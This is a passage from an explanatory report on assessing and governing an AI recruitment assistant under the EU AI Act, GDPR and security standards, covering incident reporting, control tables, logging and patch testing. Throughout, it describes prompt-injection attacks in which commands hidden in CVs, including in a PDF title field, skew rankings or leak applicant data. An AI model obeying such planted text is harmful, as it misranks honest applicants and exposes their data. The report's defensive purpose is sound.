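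Security and safety staff may also disagree about when to repair the assistant. Security staff will want to do it at once, but before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The company can switch off feedback messages, save a complete copy of the assistant and its logs, and then change only the live version. It should check that the copy will run, because the supplier could replace the rented model before an investigator asks to see it.

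The employer must tell the 340 applicants without undue delay if the leak puts them at high risk. A leak of phone numbers and salaries might not meet that test, but a leaked CV that mentions an illness could. The employer can tell applicants which details leaked and what to watch for, such as fraudulent calls about a job, without disclosing the command that caused the leak.

### Reporting through a single entry point

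In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting organisations file one report through a single EU entry point run by ENISA, which would pass it to the relevant authorities. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus on data, privacy and cybersecurity, which is separate from the omnibus that amended the AI Act. It covered reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and the EU's laws on financial firms' digital resilience, critical organisations and electronic identity, but not reports of serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act.

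The proposal would also change the GDPR, giving organisations 96 hours to notify the authority and requiring them to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. If the leaked details were minor, the employer in the example might no longer have to tell the authority.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that this position replaces the EU entry point with one in each member state, alongside an EU-level information point. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* adds that the Council wants more uniform rules for notifications, including cross-border ones. Both reports describe cybersecurity and data incidents without mentioning the AI Act, so the recruitment company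 should plan to file its Article 73 report separately.

None of this is law yet. Talks between the Council and the European Parliament can start only when the Parliament has its own position. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split within the EPP, its largest group. Until the institutions agree, the existing deadlines and addresses apply.

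### Who sees the reports, and how many there are

A company may hesitate to report an incident if the report could reach a competitor, a journalist or an opposing lawyer. Under NIS2, a notification does not in itself increase the organisation's liability, but an authority can still investigate what the report describes.

The AI Act's confidentiality rules in Article 78 also cover incident reports, but authorities may share a report with one another. If an incident involves fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. California's SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from the state's public records law.

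Early reports of exploited flaws are especially risky because they may describe an attack that has no fix. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the national response team that first receives a notification normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. In exceptional cases, it can delay this on cybersecurity grounds, including when the flaw is already going through coordinated disclosure. The company should therefore say in its first notification if a finder has agreed to stay silent until a certain date, so that the authorities do not accidentally break the agreement.

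Confidentiality also makes it hard to tell whether the rules work. Neither the AI Office nor California appears to have published how many AI incident reports it has received. There has been little opportunity for reports about hiring systems under Article 73. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor are useful for finding examples, but they rely heavily on news coverage, so their totals may rise because of increased coverage rather than increased harm.

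From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined figures on critical safety incidents. A low count could mean that serious incidents are rare, that SB 53's definition excludes most of them, or that developers do not report them. To tell these explanations apart, readers would need to know how many incidents the state learned of from sources other than developers.

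## How organisations run the combined assessment

After the leak of applicants' data, the company could base every report on one dated record. It can organise the whole assessment similarly, with one register of risks, one store of evidence and one table that links each control (the auditors' word for a safeguard) to the rules it helps meet.

The register is the joint table of harms, with an owner, a limit and a review date added to each row. The row for hidden text, for example, would list the head of engineering as the owner and 15 lost interviews a month as the limit. The register can use attack labels from a published list such as Cisco's, so that an outside tester's findings go into the right rows.

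The evidence store holds test results and the conditions under which they apply. An entry for the career-break test might record:

- the result, that no CV moved by more than one place in 200 matched pairs
- the versions of the model, parser, filter and scoring instruction
- the vacancies and file types that the test covered
- who ran the test, and when
- the claims that rely on it
- the changes that would make it out of date, such as a new model

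The last item lets the company find every result affected by a change. If the supplier replaces the model, one search finds both the career-break test and the attack tests, even though different people ran them.

EU law sometimes encourages such reuse. Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. Amended Article 27(4), adopted in July 2026, lets them refer to an existing data protection impact assessment or copy the relevant parts. A city council that uses the recruitment assistant could therefore describe its handling of applicants' data once. It would still have to cover the penalty on career breaks in the rights assessment if the privacy assessment had left it out.

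### A control table for the recruitment assistant

Article numbers in this table refer to the AI Act unless it names another law.

| Control | Rules it serves | Rule that limits it | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filtering: compare extracted text with the visible page; send mismatches to a recruiter | Articles 9 (risk management), 13 (instructions for use) and 15 (robustness and cybersecurity); Cyber Resilience Act, if employers install the program | Equality law, if false alarms fall mainly on one group | Planted commands that got through; honest files flagged, by type |
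| Access limits: the chat opens only the logged-in applicant's record | Article 15; GDPR Articles 25 (data protection by design) and 32 (security) | Article 14: recruiters must see enough to judge a ranking | Extraction attempts; tests with similar names |
| Logging: record versions, filter results, ranks and approvals | Articles 12 and 19 (automatic records), 72 (monitoring after release) and 73 (incidents) | GDPR Article 5: collect and keep no more than necessary | Share of past rankings that staff can reconstruct from the log |
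| Human review: a recruiter approves every rejection | Articles 14 (human oversight) and 26 (deployers' duties); GDPR Article 22 (automated decisions) | GDPR Article 32: every recruiter's account is another way in | Share of deliberately bad drafts that recruiters stop |

One test can be used for several rules, though often with extra work. For example, the finding that 4 of 200 planted commands worked can be used as it stands for Articles 13 and 15, but Article 9 also requires the risk estimate based on that finding.

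The table also shows how many rules depend on a single control. When the tester put a command in the PDF's title field, the filter's old 2% figure became misleading under all four rules in its row. A company with a separate spreadsheet for each law might correct the figure in one and leave it in the others.

A full row proves little by itself, because anyone can write "Article 14" beside human review even if recruiters approve every draft unread. The table has only 14 links between a control and a rule, so the company can write a sentence to justify each one.

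### What the standards cover and leave out

Published standards offer methods for much of this work, but the company will need several of them. ISO/IEC 27001 describes how an organisation should manage information security, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, applies a similar structure to AI. Firms can be certified to both. The European version of ISO/IEC 42001 came out in 2026 with the same requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026), a page from BSI, Britain's standards body. A certificate shows how a firm manages its AI, but it is weak evidence that a particular product ranks people fairly.

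In October 2026, ISO and IEC published guidance on attacks specific to AI, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (ISO/IEC 27090). It describes the consequences of these attacks and ways to detect and reduce them.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) covers safety, security, fairness and transparency under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations that use it choose their own tests and limits.

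NIST's newer work concentrates on cybersecurity and is unfinished. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) drafted a profile that adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Comments closed in January 2026, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still gives its status as "Reviewing Comments". ("SI" is the administration's new term for AI.)

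A second NIST project will select security controls for five uses of AI from the agency's large catalogue. NIST hoped to release the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. The recruitment assistant is an adapted generative model, which falls under a different use, so the outline is only a partial guide.

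ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard that sets out 13 principles, from design to disposal, and indicates who is mainly responsible for each. Most concern security, but one covers human responsibility and another communication with users and affected people. The standard is finished, but in January 2026 Wired-Gov reported that ETSI was still developing the companion document for checking whether a firm conforms.

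According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard written for the AI Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for citation in the Official Journal. Providers that follow a cited standard have a legal advantage, because authorities presume that they meet the requirements it covers.

The first was EN 18286, on the quality management system that Article 17 requires. CEN and CENELEC, which wrote the standard, say in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) explains that firms already using ISO/IEC 42001 can follow a mapping between that standard and the Act's obligations.

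Two drafts are closer to the recruitment company's daily work. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces part of prEN 18228, which requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but gives no acceptable levels. A note in the draft confirms that foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional, which supports listing accidents and attacks together. The other draft, prEN 18282, covers cybersecurity and defines direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which Article 15 mentions by name.

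The drafts use "risk" differently. In prEN 18282, a cybersecurity risk is potential loss or disruption to an AI system, and a note refers to harm to an organisation. prEN 18228 covers harm to people and excludes risks that organisations face. If hidden white text in a CV corrupts an AI system's ranking of applicants, the corrupted ranking falls under prEN 18282, while the harm to another applicant who loses an interview falls under prEN 18228. Findings under prEN 18282 feed into the overall risk process, but the company still has to work out who is harmed when an attack succeeds.

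| Standard | Covers | Leaves out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Management of information security | Unfair results without a breach | 2022 edition |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI across an organisation | Pass marks for a product | Published 2023; European version 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks specific to AI | Harm without an attacker | Published October 2026 |
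| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Safety, security, fairness and transparency in outline | Fixed tests and limits | Version 1.0, 2023 |
| NIST cybersecurity profile | Security of AI; AI in attack and defence | Harm without an attacker | Preliminary draft |
| NIST control overlays | Confidentiality, integrity and availability in five uses | Harm without an attacker | Concept paper and one outline |
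| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security over the life cycle, by role | Fairness of results | Published December 2025 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Pass marks for a product | In legal effect since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Acceptable levels of risk | Draft; publication planned for March 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Attacks specific to AI | Conventional IT security | Draft; publication planned for January 2027 |

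EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If prEN 18228 comes out on 30 March 2027 and takes as long, providers of hiring systems will have only about five months before the high-risk rules start. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German consultation on prEN 18228 ran until 11 November.

To save time, the standards bodies may skip the final vote when a consultation goes well. If they do, they address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A mistake that a commenter found could therefore remain in the first edition.

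### Standards for the AI Act and product law together

A manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI may have to run overlapping tests to comply with both device law and the AI Act. Under the amended Article 40(2) of the AI Act, the Commission must therefore request "without undue delay" standards that help with joint compliance. According to recital 21 of the 2026 regulation, these standards should reduce repeated testing, documentation and reporting, particularly for small firms.

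The new standards must build on ones already cited in the Official Journal under each law. The first one cited under the AI Act covered only quality management, so joint standards on risk or cybersecurity may take years. Manufacturers can already save some work by adding the AI Act's quality management requirements to the system they run under product law. The recruitment company will benefit little, because the article does not apply to hiring software.

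### One team, or two teams and a shared gate

A company can put all its testers in one team, as Microsoft does, or keep separate safety and security teams and require both to approve the product's release. The second arrangement is known as a shared gate.

A single team suits a small company, which may have only four or five people to do the whole assessment. But the manager's background may determine what gets tested. A former security engineer may fill the schedule with attack tests, which are easy to count, and leave only two days for testing fairness.

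Majumdar and colleagues recommend mixed teams. Technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts check for conflicts with regulation, and specialists in the field assess the effects on users. They cite research that most company employees who do red teaming know little about languages, history, law or ethics. The recruitment company's engineers would need to work with a recruiter and an employment lawyer, at least part-time.

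Separate teams keep their expertise, but a shared approval step before release can be slow. If two teams each need a week and work in turn, a release takes two weeks, and a repair in the second week sends it back to the first team. Testing in parallel shortens the wait. The teams may also start to trade favours by overlooking each other's weak results.

Under either arrangement, the company could ask one person to argue against each release. The role should rotate, because others may stop listening to someone who always objects. Majumdar and colleagues describe an intelligence unit with a similar role, Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side"), which Israel set up after the 1973 Yom Kippur War to challenge prevailing assumptions.

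The AI Act requires quality management in proportion to the provider's size but does not prescribe a structure. The 2026 amendments let independent small and medium-sized firms meet some elements of quality management in a simplified way.

The provider of a high-risk system must draw up and sign an EU declaration of conformity, and by doing so takes responsibility for compliance. The declaration must state the signatory's name and function, but the Act lets the provider choose who signs. A sensible division is for testers to sign their reports, the heads of safety and security to sign that the product meets its limits, and an executive to sign the declaration. The executive should also have approved the limits before testing, since prEN 18228 treats the policy on acceptable risk as a management responsibility. An outside auditor, such as those that six American companies have agreed to hire,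 can add an opinion, but the provider remains responsible for compliance.

### When the supplier holds the evidence

The company has to answer for the assistant even where the supplier holds the proof. A written division of work, which could go into the contracts, reduces the chance that each firm leaves a task to another:

| Work | Model supplier | Recruitment company (provider) | Employer (deployer) |
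|---|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Reports the model's known failures | Lists harms to applicants and their causes | Adds local vacancies and working practices |
| Input filtering | Trains the model to resist planted commands | Builds and tests the filter | Reports honest files that the filter flags |
| Access limits | Protects CVs on its servers | Enforces one record per applicant | Closes the accounts of recruiters who leave |
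| Logging | Records the model version for each request | Records filter results, ranks and approvals | Keeps the logs it controls; decides how to use applicants' data |
| Human review | Explains the model's known limits | Builds the approval step and says what to check | Chooses and trains recruiters and gives them time |

The company can ask the supplier for test results, for access to run its own tests, or for a statement from an outside assessor. The supplier's results cost little, but they usually come from tasks other than the company's own. Running its own tests gives the company the most relevant evidence, but it must pay for the work and sees only how the model behaves. An outside assessor can examine material that the supplier would not show a customer, but the company depends on the assessor's choice of questions.

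If the supplier offers only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the company knows that the supplier has a management system but not how often the model follows instructions in a CV. The company would have to measure that itself, use controls outside the model to limit the damage, or change supplier.

Employers also have to send evidence back to the company. If recruiters at one firm start overruling a third of the rankings, that firm may be the first to see the effect of a model update. The contract should specify how quickly the firm must report this to the company.

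### When a quick patch invalidates safety tests

Security staff want to fix vulnerabilities quickly, but a fix may change how the assistant treats honest applicants. Half of the campaign's 1,600 trials ran with the filter on, so patching the filter makes those 800 results out of date. The other 800 results are still valid for the assistant without a filter.

Suppose repeating the 800 trials takes two days. At 15 lost interviews a month, the title-field trick costs one interview in that time. A faulty patch could do more harm. If it garbled 1% of honest CVs and cost those applicants their chance of an interview, about 13 people would lose out in two days. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of such a fault exceeds

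1 ÷ 13 ≈ 8%

A short test can change the answer. If the fault affects 1% of honest CVs, a run of 200 will reveal it at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Suppose the developers think there is a 10% chance that the patch has this fault. If all 200 CVs come through intact, the chance falls to about 1.5%, and the company can install the patch while the longer test continues. If a flaw exposes the whole applicant database, the company should switch off the affected function immediately and calculate the probabilities afterwards.

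Before the first release, the company can prepare for this by describing likely patches and the tests each must pass. Under the AI Act, a change that the provider planned for in its initial conformity assessment is not a "substantial modification", so it does not require a new assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts similar plans for medical devices. The draft standard prEN 18282 also has a clause on which events in a system's life should trigger testing.

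Advance plans can fall short because attackers choose which vulnerability to exploit, and the patch may change a part of the system that the plan doesn't cover. A short test finds only the faults it was designed to find. The company should therefore keep the previous version ready so that it can restore it within minutes.

### When security logs collide with privacy

Investigators want complete logs because they can't know in advance which details will matter. Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Amended Article 2(7) confirms that data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act. The GDPR limits what personal data a company collects and how long the company keeps it.

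If the company stored every CV in its security log for six months, the log would hold 120,000 CVs. A thief would then gain more from the log than from the live database, so the logging would create a new risk.

One remedy is to keep two logs. The first covers every application but contains only the time, the software versions, the filter's result, the rank, the approval and a code in place of the applicant's name. The second holds the full text of CVs that the filter flagged, with stricter access controls and a shorter retention period. In the earlier example, the second log would hold about 120 CVs a month instead of 20,000. The coded log is still personal data, because the company can match the codes to applicants.

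The two logs fail when the filter misses an attack. Nobody flagged the CVs with commands in the title field, so the company would not have their text when it learned of the trick. It could also keep a random 1% of the unflagged CVs for six months. If 20 applicants a month used the trick, 120 would have done so in that time, and the chance that the sample contained at least one of their CVs would be

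1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70%

That might be enough to find out how the attack worked, but it would not identify everyone who lost an interview. The employer must also agree to the arrangement, because it decides how to use its applicants' data.

### When a checklist replaces testing

Filling in a control table is easier than testing the controls, and a manager with a deadline may settle for a completed table. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes an exercise done for show unless the organisation tracks each finding, ranks it by risk and fixes it.

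The company can require a recent attempt to defeat each control before anyone marks it as working. To test human review, it could slip 20 deliberately wrong rejections into a month's drafts and block them from going out. If recruiters catch only 5, the control is failing.

This remedy can also become a formality. Recruiters may learn to recognise the planted drafts, and whoever writes them can make them too easy. An outsider should therefore write some of them, perhaps from real mistakes that applicants have reported. The company should tell recruiters that it runs these tests, but not when.

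### Does a joint assessment find more?

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not compare Microsoft's single team with separate teams working on the same products, and Majumdar and colleagues argue for mixed teams without measuring those teams' results. The recruitment company therefore cannot learn from either account whether joint work would find more problems or cost less.

The company can collect some evidence of its own. Before it merges the work, it could let both teams examine the same version separately and compare their lists. Suppose the security team finds 30 problems, the safety team finds 24, and 12 appear on both lists. Together they have found 42. If the teams searched independently and every problem was equally easy to find, the total would be about

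30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

so about 18 would remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is probably too high here, because the teams look in different places and would share few findings even if few problems remained to be found. A joint team could then spend the same number of hours on that version and count the new problems it finds. Its members should not have worked on the first two searches, because that would give them an advantage.
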